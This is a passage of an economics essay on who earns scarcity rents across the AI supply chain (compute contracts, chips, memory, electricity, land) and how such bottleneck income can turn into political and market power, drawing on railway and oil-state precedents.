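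Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion instead of a loss. Even with those charges, it would have made a small profit if the short-term compute had cost 12 per cent less. The adjusted operating margin, which leaves out the donation charges and pay in shares, is a better guide to the cost of the shortage. Nolan reports that it fell from 19 to 15 per cent, largely because of the short-term contracts. On quarterly revenue of $17.0 billion, that four-point fall is about $0.7 billion.

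The research firm Sacra puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at 1.72 times its spending on compute and infrastructure, down from 2.08 times in the second quarter. That implies spending rose by $4.3 billion, from $5.6 billion to about $9.9 billion. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion, so payments to Anthropic's infrastructure suppliers rose by about 80 cents for each additional dollar of revenue.

Less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of the year went to serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). That is less than about 18 cents per dollar of its $16.3 billion revenue. Customers therefore pay far more than it costs to run the model for them, and the difference is largely a payment for innovation. But Anthropic has to keep improving its models to keep earning that payment, so it spends much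 of the money on research compute. Part of the payment for innovation therefore also goes to the owners of scarce hardware. If rival developers do the same and none gains a lead, their shareholders may keep little, although customers get better models.

### Who holds the contract

Developers that signed contracts before prices rose receive some of the scarcity income. If a developer has agreed to rent a chip for $3 an hour and the market price rises to $5, the developer keeps the $2 difference. If the market price falls to $1.50, the developer overpays by $1.50 an hour, provided it can still pay.

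Anthropic has committed about $895.4 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, including about $121.3 billion for Google's cloud. The total is more than 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, though the payments are spread over about two decades. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in compute payments outside that total.

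Much of the equipment and property Anthropic uses will belong to other companies. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Its promise to pay for these leases helps the owners borrow money to build. Anthropic's own customers have made no such promise (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*), so a fall in demand would squeeze its margins. For now it has plenty of money, with $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September.

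Some contracts that look long give little protection. Anthropic will pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at a data centre in Memphis, according to SpaceX's prospectus, as reported by CNBC and cited by youraireference.pages.dev (2026). But either company can cancel with 90 days' notice. SpaceX can threaten to cancel to get a higher price if compute becomes scarcer, and Anthropic can do the same to get a lower one if compute becomes plentiful.

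Cloud companies don't all profit equally from renting out chips. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon's cloud division made an operating profit of $11.4 billion on sales of $33.0 billion, a margin of 35 per cent. In the same quarter CoreWeave, which borrows heavily to buy Nvidia chips, made an operating profit of $52 million on sales of nearly $1.4 billion and paid about $311 million in interest. The comparison is loose because Amazon's division also sells storage, databases and many other services. But a company that borrows to buy scarce chips at full price may pass most of the scarcity income to the chip designer and have little left after paying its lenders.

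### How much of the hardware profit is rent

An invented example shows why Nvidia's margin is hard to divide between scarcity rent and the reward for a better design. An AI chip costs $10,000 to make and sells for $40,000. A rival chip does half as much work and, during a shortage, sells for $20,000. If both companies could suddenly produce as many chips as anyone wanted, competition might push the rival's price down to its cost of $12,000. The better chip, which does twice the work, would then be worth $24,000. In that case, $16,000 of the original $40,000 was scarcity rent and $14,000 was the reward for the better design, which must also pay for the company's research.

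Nobody can observe that second price, but changes in margins give some evidence. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 74.8 per cent in the latest quarter, up from 73.4 per cent a year earlier and about 65 per cent in the financial year that ended in January 2022, before ChatGPT. Most of the margin therefore predates the AI boom and probably reflects Nvidia's lead over its rivals. But Nvidia now charges about four times its production costs, up from about three times in that financial year, though its mix of products has also changed.

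SK hynix's results look much more like a shortage. The company makes ordinary server memory and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of chips that sit next to an AI processor and supply it with data. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was 104.6 trillion won, 328 per cent more than a year earlier, and its operating profit was 83.3 trillion won, up 632 per cent. These figures imply that revenue rose by about 80 trillion won while operating costs rose by only 8 trillion, so most of the revenue increase must have come from higher prices rather than higher output. In February 2026 the research firm TrendForce was already forecasting a rise of 90 to 95 per cent in contract prices for conventional memory in a single quarter.

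A year ago, SK hynix's operating margin was about 47 per cent. At that margin, it would have earned about 19 trillion won on its current costs. The remaining 65 trillion won of its operating profit, or $49 billion in one quarter, is a rough estimate of the additional scarcity rent. Some of that comes from better products, as the company has begun selling a new generation of HBM, but last year's profit already included some rent. Shareholders don't receive the full amount, because net profit was 39.8 trillion won after tax and non-operating items (SK hynix 2026).

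Buyers outside AI pay part of this rent. Memory makers can use some of the same factory space for HBM and for the memory in phones and laptops, so switching capacity to AI makes ordinary memory scarcer too.

TSMC makes the most advanced chips for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Apple, yet its operating profit was less than half of SK hynix's. One reason is that the newest chips are expensive to make at first. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes a recent fall in TSMC's gross margin to its new 2-nanometre process. TSMC may also charge less than a shortage would allow, because customers who feel exploited have more reason to support a competitor. Its customers would then receive some of the rent, and Nvidia's profit may include rent from TSMC's factories as well as from its own designs.

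### Whether cheaper models raise or lower spending on compute

Engineers keep finding ways to run models of a given quality on less hardware. Each task then needs less compute, but people run more tasks because the price falls. The elasticity of demand for AI use determines whether total compute use rises or falls.

The table shows what happens when an improvement halves the compute needed per task, assuming that the price of compute stays the same and developers pass the whole saving on to customers. Compute use starts at 100 in each case. If compute is the only cost, the price of a task halves. If compute makes up 60 per cent of the price, the price falls by only 30 per cent, so the number of tasks grows less.

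| Elasticity of demand for AI use | Compute use if compute is the whole price | Compute use if compute is 60% of the price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71 | 60 |
| 1 | 100 | 71 |
| 1.5 | 141 | 85 |
| 2 | 200 | 102 |

In the first column, total spending on compute rises if the elasticity is above one, while in the second the elasticity has to be almost two. The first column also applies when compute is only part of the price, as long as the developer keeps the same percentage markup, because the price then falls in proportion to cost.

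Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimate that the short-run price elasticity of demand is just above one. They conclude that the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency increases the total use of a resource, has limited scope. Companies may need years to reorganise their work around cheaper AI, so the long-run elasticity could be much higher. But if customers are partly switching from one model to another, total AI use responds less to price changes than the use of a single model does.

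With an elasticity near one, efficiency gains alone can't explain why spending on compute has grown so quickly. Better models also do things that earlier ones could not do at any price, which increases demand even when prices stay the same. Anthropic's filing shows how much this can distort a simple estimate of elasticity. Price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue growth between the second and third quarters. At the old prices, third-quarter revenue would have been about $17.6 billion, so prices fell by an average of roughly 3 per cent while use rose by about 52 per cent. Dividing the rise in use by the fall in prices gives an elasticity of about 15, which is far too high to be a response to price alone, so most of the growth must have come from better products and new customers.

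The effect on hardware owners also depends on why the price falls. When a developer cuts its price to compete, each task still needs as much compute as before, so any extra use increases demand for compute. Price wars between model developers therefore help hardware owners whenever the elasticity of demand is above zero, whereas more efficient software may not.

Rental prices for chips can change direction within months. Amazon cut the prices of many Nvidia-based cloud servers by up to 45 per cent in June 2025. In January 2026 it raised the price of reserving a server with eight H200 chips by 15 per cent, from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour. Computer hardware normally becomes cheaper to rent as it ages, so the increase suggests demand was growing faster than the supply of newer chips. Anthropic's third-quarter bill suggests capacity at short notice was still expensive in late 2026.

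AI companies also ration compute among their customers. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, charged 50 to 75 per cent less overnight for several months in 2025, and OpenAI offers half-price processing to customers who can wait up to a day for results. These discounts move flexible work to hours when machines would otherwise be idle. Subscribers who pay a flat monthly fee have no reason to limit their use, and Anthropic introduced weekly limits in August 2025 to restrain its heaviest subscribers. Such limits protect other customers from delays, but they block valuable requests as well as trivial ones once a customer reaches them.

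### Power stations and other people's bills

PJM runs the largest electricity market in the United States, covering all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC. It holds auctions in which power stations offer to be available when demand is highest. All winning bidders in an area normally receive the same price, on top of what they earn from selling electricity. Prices jumped in the auction for the year beginning in June 2025.

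| Year beginning in June | Price per megawatt per day | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion |

An old power station with 1,000 megawatts of accepted capacity would earn $10.6 million a year at the first price and $121.7 million at the last. If its running costs have not changed, the extra $111 million is scarcity rent. The last two prices were at a cap that PJM had agreed with state governments. Without the cap, the December 2025 auction, which covers the year beginning in June 2027, would have set a price of about $530 per megawatt-day.

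Monitoring Analytics, the independent monitor of the PJM market, calculates that existing and expected data centres added $23.1 billion to the cost of the last three auctions, which totalled $47.2 billion. Data centres pay part of this through their own bills, so the cost to other customers is somewhat lower. Some of the demand was only a forecast when the auctions took place. If some of those data centres never open, households and businesses will still have paid extra to supply them.

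The high price is useful if it leads someone to build. But a power station that opens in five years won't lower the price next year. The price cap reduces both the scarcity income and the incentive to build.

### Sites with a connection, and homes near the laboratories

Land is plentiful in most of the United States, but few sites have both permission for a data centre and a large electricity connection. If a company could earn $50 million a year from one of these sites after all costs except land, and the next-best site would have to wait four years for electricity, the first site is worth up to $200 million more, before discounting. Over 100 acres, that is $2 million an acre. The premium comes from the connection and would shrink if the grid company could connect the other site in a year.

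In November 2025 Amazon paid a housebuilder $700 million for about 193 acres in Prince William County, Virginia, or around $3.6 million an acre. The county had rezoned the land for data centres, so the price includes the value of that permission as well as the value of the site's location in the world's largest cluster of data centres. The landowner receives this income even though public decisions created much of the value.

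Housing near AI employers can gain value too. San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, had some of the fastest rent growth of any large American city in 2025, according to the rental site Apartment List. The city builds few homes, so highly paid new arrivals mostly compete for existing ones. Some of the growth was a recovery from a sharp fall in rents during the pandemic, and the figures don't measure how much of it AI caused. Tenants who earn nothing from AI also pay the higher rents.

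### How long hardware can stay scarce

Economists call income from a temporary shortage a quasi-rent. It lasts until new supply, a substitute or weaker demand ends the shortage. High profits encourage companies to build factories. These take years to finish, so many can open at about the same time and push prices down.

Memory has gone through this cycle repeatedly. SK hynix made an operating profit of 20.8 trillion won in 2018 but 2.7 trillion in 2019, after supply caught up with demand. In 2023 it lost 7.7 trillion won. Prices fall quickly in a glut because most of a factory's costs are fixed, so makers keep selling as long as the price covers materials and energy. If the elasticity of demand is 0.5 and supply is 20 per cent higher than the market expected, the price would fall by about 31 per cent. SK hynix would still make an operating profit after that, since prices would have to fall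 by around 80 per cent to eliminate its latest one. But in some past downturns the price of memory has fallen by more than half.

Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*, sees long contracts and limited supply replacing memory's old cycle, at least for now. SK hynix has signed agreements with 14 large customers, usually for five years. 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, reports that customers want more than twice what the company can supply and that it has effectively sold its main memory products through 2029. SK hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030 because new production methods are difficult and factories take time to build. It also argues that new factories will add less supply than they used to, since advanced memory takes more steps and resources to make.

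The seller making these statements benefits when customers believe them. Its signed agreements cover just over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, and its claim to be sold out through 2029 also counts orders still under negotiation. Customers who fear a shortage may order the same chips from several suppliers and cancel some of the orders later. The agreements include deposits to discourage this, but their prices can still move with the market within an agreed range, which would slow a fall in profits but not prevent it.

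SK hynix is preparing for possible oversupply. 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*, report that the company will build the shells of new factories early but open the clean rooms in stages and install equipment as demand requires. Having the shells ready lets it respond faster to a shortage, and an empty shell costs far less than an idle factory. The plan works only if competitors show the same restraint. Analysts at Bernstein estimate that Samsung overtook SK hynix in HBM sales in the third quarter, so at least one competitor is expanding quickly.

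Chip manufacturing is also growing. TSMC is building or equipping about 20 factories at once, compared with its usual four or five, and plans to spend up to $64 billion in 2026. To earn a 10 per cent return on that, it needs $6.4 billion a year in profit after recovering the money it spent. If AI demand keeps growing, this investment will relieve the shortage and still earn an ordinary return. If demand stalls, the factories will keep producing, because closing them wouldn't recover the construction cost.

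Buyers are learning to use less of what is scarce. Some of SK hynix's customers have switched from stacks of 12 memory chips to stacks of eight, which lets them build more AI processors with the same amount of memory. SK hynix rightly calls this evidence of strong demand, but it also shows that buyers can economise. Large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon also design their own chips, which gives them an alternative to Nvidia.

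Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). These commitments secure scarce components but leave Nvidia responsible for them if customers buy less. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to between 71 and 72 per cent in the next quarter. More expensive memory or the introduction of a new product could explain the fall. If memory is the cause, some of Nvidia's profit is already moving to its memory suppliers.

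The PHLX index of American-listed chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, even as the companies reported record profits. Share prices can fall while profits rise because they depend on profits expected many years ahead. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a rent of $100 a year for ten years is worth about $614 today. If investors come to expect the rent to last only six and a half years, its value falls by a quarter. Investors may instead have expected smaller profits or demanded a higher return for the risk, and it is impossible to tell which from the index alone. Reuters reported in November that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' election victory would slow data-centre construction.

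Electricity contracts may last much longer than the shortage of chips. Some of Anthropic's power agreements run for 20 years, while its chip leases run for about five. If demand for AI falls after five years, Anthropic could stop renting chips but still owe 15 years of payments for power. Its power suppliers would keep collecting income from today's shortage long after it ended, as long as Anthropic could still pay.

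### Votes, queues and licences

Building more factories doesn't end a shortage caused by legal restrictions. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures restricting data-centre construction, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry on nearly all of them. The industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents objected to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution, which affect neighbours who receive little of the income from a data centre.

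A local ban on data centres lowers the value of land where one might have been built and raises the value of suitable land elsewhere, because companies that still want to build have fewer places to choose from. Owners of approved sites and existing data centres gain, so part of the industry has a reason to welcome restrictions on everyone else. One town's ban has little effect on the national supply of compute while other towns still accept projects. If dozens of places with good electricity connections refuse, the effect could be large and would last until voters or legislators changed the rules.

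Grid queues limit the supply of power even though nobody has decided to limit it. A new power station has to wait while engineers study whether the grid can handle it. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that nearly 2,300 gigawatts of proposed generation and storage were waiting for a connection in the United States at the end of 2024, more than the capacity of all the country's existing power stations. Typical projects that opened in 2023 had waited almost five years. Many proposals are speculative because a place in the queue costs little, and the extra proposals delay everyone. Utilities face the same problem with data centres when one developer requests power from several of them but intends to build only one site.

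Export licences reduce demand by keeping some buyers out. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Overseas data centres had let Chinese laboratories use Nvidia chips without importing them. Nvidia already assumes no sales of data-centre processors to China in its forecast for the next quarter. The restrictions leave more chips for other buyers, which should lower the scarcity rent outside China. Inside China, compute becomes scarcer, so Chinese chipmakers and anyone who can smuggle in foreign chips can charge more. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times, the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas data centres.

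## How income from a bottleneck becomes power

When the US government refuses a licence to export chips, it earns nothing from them but decides who can use them. Someone whose pension fund holds Nvidia shares gets part of the income from scarce chips but has no say over who can use them. Income and power often end up with the same people, because money can buy influence and control can bring in money. But neither guarantees the other, so a claim that one led to the other needs evidence in each case.

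### Refusing access

Suppose the owner of the full dock also runs a carrier. It earns 4,000 a day whether it sells all 100 places to rivals for 40 each or uses them itself, so an owner that can charge the full value of access gains nothing by shutting rivals out. If a regulator caps the fee at 10, selling the places brings in only 1,000 a day, while using them still brings in 4,000. A price cap without a duty to serve everyone therefore gives the owner a reason to exclude rivals. The owner also has a reason to exclude them if it fears that a large customer will one day build its own dock.

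American railways eventually had such a duty. Kshirsagar explains in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that railways charged by weight and distance, so a farmer who switched to a more valuable crop kept the gain. Railways also couldn't easily see which farms were most profitable, and farming took skills they did not have. Cloud companies face fewer limits. No regulator caps what they charge for AI, they can tell from usage which applications are succeeding, and Microsoft and Google already sell software that competes with their customers' products.

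The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. It also says that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon, so neither depends on a single supplier. A supplier's refusal to rent to them would still hurt during a shortage, when replacement capacity is expensive or unavailable. Kshirsagar shows that cloud companies have the means and the motive to disadvantage AI developers, but gives no case of one cutting a developer off.

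### Political influence and the incentive to limit supply

An owner can also protect its income through politics. If the owner sells access to the dock, widening it from 100 places to 120 would cost the owner 1,600 a day and leave buyers 2,200 a day better off in total. But no buyer would gain more than 20 on a shipment, so few would bother to campaign, while the owner would pay up to 1,600 a day to stop the work. The owner can win even though buyers have more at stake in total, because a hundred buyers would have to organise and the owner can act alone.

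Nineteenth-century railways are the usual warning about how income from a bottleneck becomes political power. According to an interview on the writer Derek Thompson's website, the railways created modern lobbying and exchanged favours with politicians and bankers they called friends. In *AI's railroad to corruption*, Zuckerman fears that concentrating power in the largest AI companies will bring back that period's corrupt politics. West (2026) told a US Senate committee in June that laws and policies had already helped a small group of Silicon Valley firms gain control of the industry.

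This argument is weakest where it assumes that spending money gets the desired result. The data-centre industry had far more money than most of its local opponents, but it lost nearly all of November's local votes. AI companies also want different things. A cloud company that pays high prices for chips and electricity has a strong reason to lobby for more of both, even if it wants fewer rivals in its own business.

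### What oil states suggest about AI revenue

A government may be less responsive to its citizens if it gets most of its money elsewhere. Suppose it raises 100 in taxes, 80 from workers and 20 from AI companies. If workers' earnings fall by a tenth, it loses 8. If workers instead pay 20 and AI companies pay 80, it loses only 2 from the same fall, so it has three quarters less financial reason to spend on schools and health. If four companies split the 80 equally, each can threaten to take away a fifth of the budget by leaving.

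Some writers predict an "intelligence curse", named after the resource curse that many political scientists see in oil states. They expect AI to replace most workers and a few companies to receive most of the income. Governments funded by taxes on those companies would have little financial reason to invest in ordinary people, who would also have lost their bargaining power at work.

*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) reviews a literature of hundreds of studies and concludes that oil wealth helps authoritarian governments survive. The most common explanation is that rulers with oil money can keep taxes low and buy off opponents, so people demand less accountability. A field experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia supports part of this explanation, because a "taxation" treatment led villagers to monitor officials more closely but a "windfall" treatment did not.

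Falling oil production offers another test, because governments can't easily choose when it starts. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) follows 36 countries from ten years before production per person peaked until 20 years after. Ten years after the peak, 33 of the 36 had become more democratic. Some of that could reflect a general trend, but after 15 years democracy scores had also risen by about 9 percentage points relative to other oil producers in the same years. Government revenue fell, protests for democracy increased and elections became more competitive, as the explanation predicts. But the countries remained much less democratic than those without oil.

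*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo 2011) disputes the link between oil and authoritarianism. It argues that comparisons between countries can mistake other lasting national differences for the effect of oil. When it instead follows countries over time, in data going back to 1800, it finds no such effect. *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross 2012) replies that the effect began only around 1980, and that allowing for this change overturns Haber and Menaldo's result. Ross is an author of all three works that find the effect, but the 2015 review cites a separate analysis of 29 studies that also finds that oil has a negative effect on democracy.

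Foreign companies took much of the income from oil until governments nationalised the industry in the 1970s. Between 1960 and 1979, oil states were as likely as others to become democratic, but afterwards countries without oil were almost three times as likely to do so. This suggests that rulers' control of the money, rather than the oil itself, hinders democracy. Private companies receive most of the income from AI, but a government that took over that income and could spend it freely might become more like an oil state.

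It is less clear that a resource curse would undo an established democracy. Ross finds mixed results for democracies, and some studies suggest that oil makes them more stable. Norway was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, and it invests the income in a public fund. But in Brazil, when federal transfers to a town rose by 10 per cent, the corruption that auditors found there rose by 10 to 12 percentage points.

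Oman and Equatorial Guinea, both autocracies, had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, but public services grew rapidly in Oman and hardly at all in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that rulers such as Oman's built welfare states because they faced a credible threat of revolt.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that governments need people as officials, soldiers and police, not only as taxpayers, and that soldiers and police can refuse orders. If AI did all of these jobs, people could keep the vote but lose much of what makes governments respect it.

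Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the economy and culture. Markets and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because neither can function without human work. Competition pushes each company and government to replace people with AI, even if nobody intends to disempower them. Companies that profit from this can spend the money to change laws and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. People might still be rich by today's standards while losing influence. In the worst case, AI systems would outbid them for land and energy, and many people could not afford necessities even as the economy grew.

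Redistribution would replace lost income, but it would not necessarily restore the power people had when the state relied on their taxes, because they would now depend on the state for payments.

Rising wages would not remove the political risk either. Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate in *Resolving the automation paradox* that the fall in labour's share of income accounted for about 16 per cent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because it came with higher output. But they warn that democratic governments could become less stable if workers own little capital. Their wage result also assumes competition, and they expect wages to fall if labour's share falls because owners extract rents.

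Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has seen a society that does not rely on human work. Oil states are only a partial precedent, since their rulers still need soldiers and officials. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress, which a shortage of chips or electricity could slow. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, counters that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. These powers protect people only if officials carry out what voters decide. Much therefore depends on whether elected governments limit the automation of armies, police forces and courts while those institutions still need people.

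### Who owns shares, homes and compute

A bottleneck can also spread power if many people own part of it, but share ownership is so concentrated that company shares do little to spread it. The poorer half of American households held 1.1 per cent of shares and mutual funds in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). The richest 1 per cent held $28.3 trillion of them in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%* (2026). The next 9 per cent held $20.9 trillion, according to another Federal Reserve series. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) reports that shares made up a record 33 per cent of household wealth at the end of 2025, so the performance of AI companies affects more of that wealth than before.

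Even dividing shares equally would spread income more than power. Small shareholders receive dividends, but executives decide which developers get chips, even when they own few shares themselves.

Ownership of housing is widely spread, since about two thirds of American households own the home they live in. No single homeowner can dictate terms to a city's tenants, but homeowners can vote together for rules that limit building, which keeps rents high. Scarce skills also stay spread out, because a rich investor can't buy up surgeons' skills the way they could buy up houses.

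Ownership of compute is more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. Smaller developers can therefore rent compute too, but they will often have to do so from one of the five largest owners.

High profits may also attract new competitors. In *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that the industry is highly innovative despite having few companies. They warn that action against monopoly could raise prices and reduce quality in the long run, because the prospect of monopoly profits encourages innovation. Leigh is more worried, pointing out in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (2026) that factories bought their own electrical machinery, while many businesses rent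 AI from a few outside companies. Those companies could come to charge the whole economy for access, like toll roads.

For now, the large consumer surplus and the price wars between model developers support Goldstein and Salib. A large surplus does not mean that buyers have power, though. A firm that pays 10 for a service worth 100 gains 90, but it loses that 90 if its supplier cuts it off and no other supplier offers something nearly as good.

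### Two monopolies in a row

Competition between owners helps buyers only if buyers can choose one owner instead of another. When handling costs 20 a shipment, a dock owner who is free to limit access sells only 70 places a day, for 70 each, and buyers pay 90 in total. If a different person owns the only road out of the dock and starts charging 10 a shipment, the price rises to 100 and shipments fall to 60 a day. The road owner earns 600 a day, but the dock owner loses 700 and buyers lose 650.

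Neither the road's owner nor the dock's owner has a reason to care about the other's losses. When each sets the fee that is best for itself, given what the other charges, both charge about 47. The table compares this with other arrangements, including two competing docks that each decide how many shipments to take.

| Arrangement | Price | Shipments a day | Owners' income a day | Consumer surplus a day |
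|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two competing docks | 67 | 93 | 4,356 | 4,356 |
| One dock | 90 | 70 | 4,900 | 2,450 |
| One dock, then one road | 113 | 47 | 4,356 | 1,089 |
| One dock, one road, one warehouse | 125 | 35 | 3,675 | 613 |

Two owners earn the same total whether they compete or control successive stages of the same route, but buyers gain four times as much when they compete. If the owners of the dock and the road merged, the price would fall from 113 to 90 and the owners would earn more. The merged company could also find it easier to shut out other carriers.

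American freight railways face a similar choice. A piece in Fortune (2026) argues for the proposed merger of Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern on the grounds that long-haul shipments often cross several railways and each handover adds time and cost. Open Markets Institute's *The Corner Newsletter* (2026) replies that the last big railway merger did not bring the traffic growth its supporters had promised. A merger could in theory reduce both handover costs and monopoly charges, though the two are distinct.

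Several successive stages of the AI supply chain earn high margins. While chip and memory makers sell everything they can produce, output is already at its limit, so another monopoly in the chain mainly takes income from the others. If supply catches up and bottleneck owners hold back production to protect their prices, each additional markup will reduce the amount of AI that buyers get.

### Would a bust make dominant firms larger?

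In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, published by the think tank Brookings, Wheeler (2026) warns that a crash could make dominant AI companies more powerful by letting them absorb weakened rivals, unless regulators act first. The article uses the American railways as a precedent. Tiarsmith (2026), in *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes*, recounts how the failure of Jay Cooke's bank in 1873 bankrupted more than 100 railways and started a five-year depression. By the early 1900s, according to Kshirsagar, seven financial groups controlled two thirds of the country's railway mileage.

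Something similar could happen with data centres. If an owner can't repay its loans and sells a data centre that cost 100 for 50, the buyer will be a company that still has cash. The most likely sellers would be smaller cloud companies that borrowed heavily to buy chips. If the five largest owners of compute bought half of what they don't already own, their share of the total would rise from 71 to about 86 per cent.

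But the railway history does not show that one crash caused the concentration. About 30 years passed between Cooke's failure and the seven groups' dominance, and the railways went through further depressions in the 1880s and 1890s. Companies also merge during booms. The Economist's *AI boom and MAGA politics fuel trillion-dollar deal frenzy* describes a record wave of mergers during the AI boom, and an earlier wave came before the 1929 crash.

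Dominant companies would have losses too. *After the AI Crash* (2026) puts the expected 2026 capital spending of Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle at about $700 billion, so they would own many of the assets that lost value. Cheaper compute would also reduce the scarcity rent, and these companies might end up with a larger share of a smaller income.

New competitors could use what bankrupt companies left behind. Railway tracks lasted for decades, and farmers kept benefiting from them no matter who owned the line. Kshirsagar doubts that AI will leave a similar legacy, because the chips are useful for only one to three years. That may be too pessimistic, since Anthropic has signed chip leases of about five years. Buildings and electricity connections also last much longer than chips, so a newcomer could install new chips at a bankrupt company's site if it could afford them.

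Governments would influence the outcome too. Baer and Wheeler (2026) argue in *Too little, too late* that competition authorities act too slowly in technology markets when they wait for harm to occur. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Sherer expects the largest companies to ask for public rescues after a crash, and a rescue would help preserve their position. Wheeler's prediction is plausible if the largest companies still have cash and regulators let them buy their rivals, but a crash alone would not guarantee it.

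### Chip exports as leverage

Governments can control a bottleneck without owning it. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years. That share had been falling, and it was smaller than the share owned by any one of the largest American cloud companies. The US government can therefore offer or withhold chips that Chinese developers badly want.

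The 5 per cent figure counts only chips that Chinese companies own, so it excludes any they rent overseas, a practice the November 2026 licensing rule is meant to limit. It also doesn't show how much of the gap is due to export restrictions.

This leverage can weaken with use. Each refusal to sell loses American chipmakers revenue and gives Chinese chipmakers customers who can't buy elsewhere, and the income can pay for better chips. A restriction that delays Chinese laboratories for two years may be worthwhile to the US government even if it speeds up the development of a substitute, but the government can't count on having the same leverage afterwards. It also needs cooperation from Taiwan, where TSMC is based, and South Korea, where SK hynix is based, which gives their governments some leverage too.

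A country without such a bottleneck may struggle to influence the terms on which it gets AI. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country where a foreign company runs the AI and charges local businesses a licence fee. The businesses deduct the fee from their taxable profits, so the country's corporate tax reaches almost none of the AI owner's income.

### When a scarce input gives lasting power

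A scarce input gives its owner lasting power when buyers have no good substitute, few others own the same input, the owner can refuse to supply, and no outside authority can set the terms. The table gives rough judgements for several of the bottlenecks already described.

| | No good substitute | Few owners | Right to refuse | No outside authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American railways around 1880 | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Mostly |
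| American railways after effective regulation | Mostly | Yes | No | No |
| Homes in a city that builds few | Mostly | No | Yes | Partly |
| The most advanced AI chips | Mostly | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI models in late 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | Mostly |

The owners of AI models nearly meet all the conditions, but competition between them gives most buyers an alternative. That protection would disappear if one developer gained a lasting lead or if rivals merged. The makers of advanced chips have more control over their customers, but governments can block sales to some of them.

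These conditions also affect one another. An owner with enough political influence can keep regulators away, and one that can refuse access can delay a substitute. Even a temporary bottleneck may lead to lasting power if its owner uses the income to gain control of another before regulators act. Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act in 1887, but regulation didn't effectively limit what railways could charge until nearly two decades later.

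## Taxes, charges and public shares in bottleneck income

A government can claim part of a scarcity rent for the public without breaking up the company that earns it. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, explain why taxing such a rent may do little damage. If machines can eventually do all human work, labour is no longer scarce, and growth continues until an input that nobody can make more of, such as land, runs short. The owners of that input then receive all the gains from further progress. Real wages can fall because workers compete with rich landowners for places to live. But a tax on land doesn't reduce the supply of land, so a government could use the revenue to compensate everyone who loses without reducing output. The result applies to the long run and assumes that other inputs can't easily replace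 land.

At the full dock, the city can charge up to 40 a shipment, or 4,000 a day, without changing the price or the number of shipments. If the dock's owner was selling access, a charge of 40 takes all of the owner's income. If trucks were queuing, nobody loses, because the charge replaces the wait.

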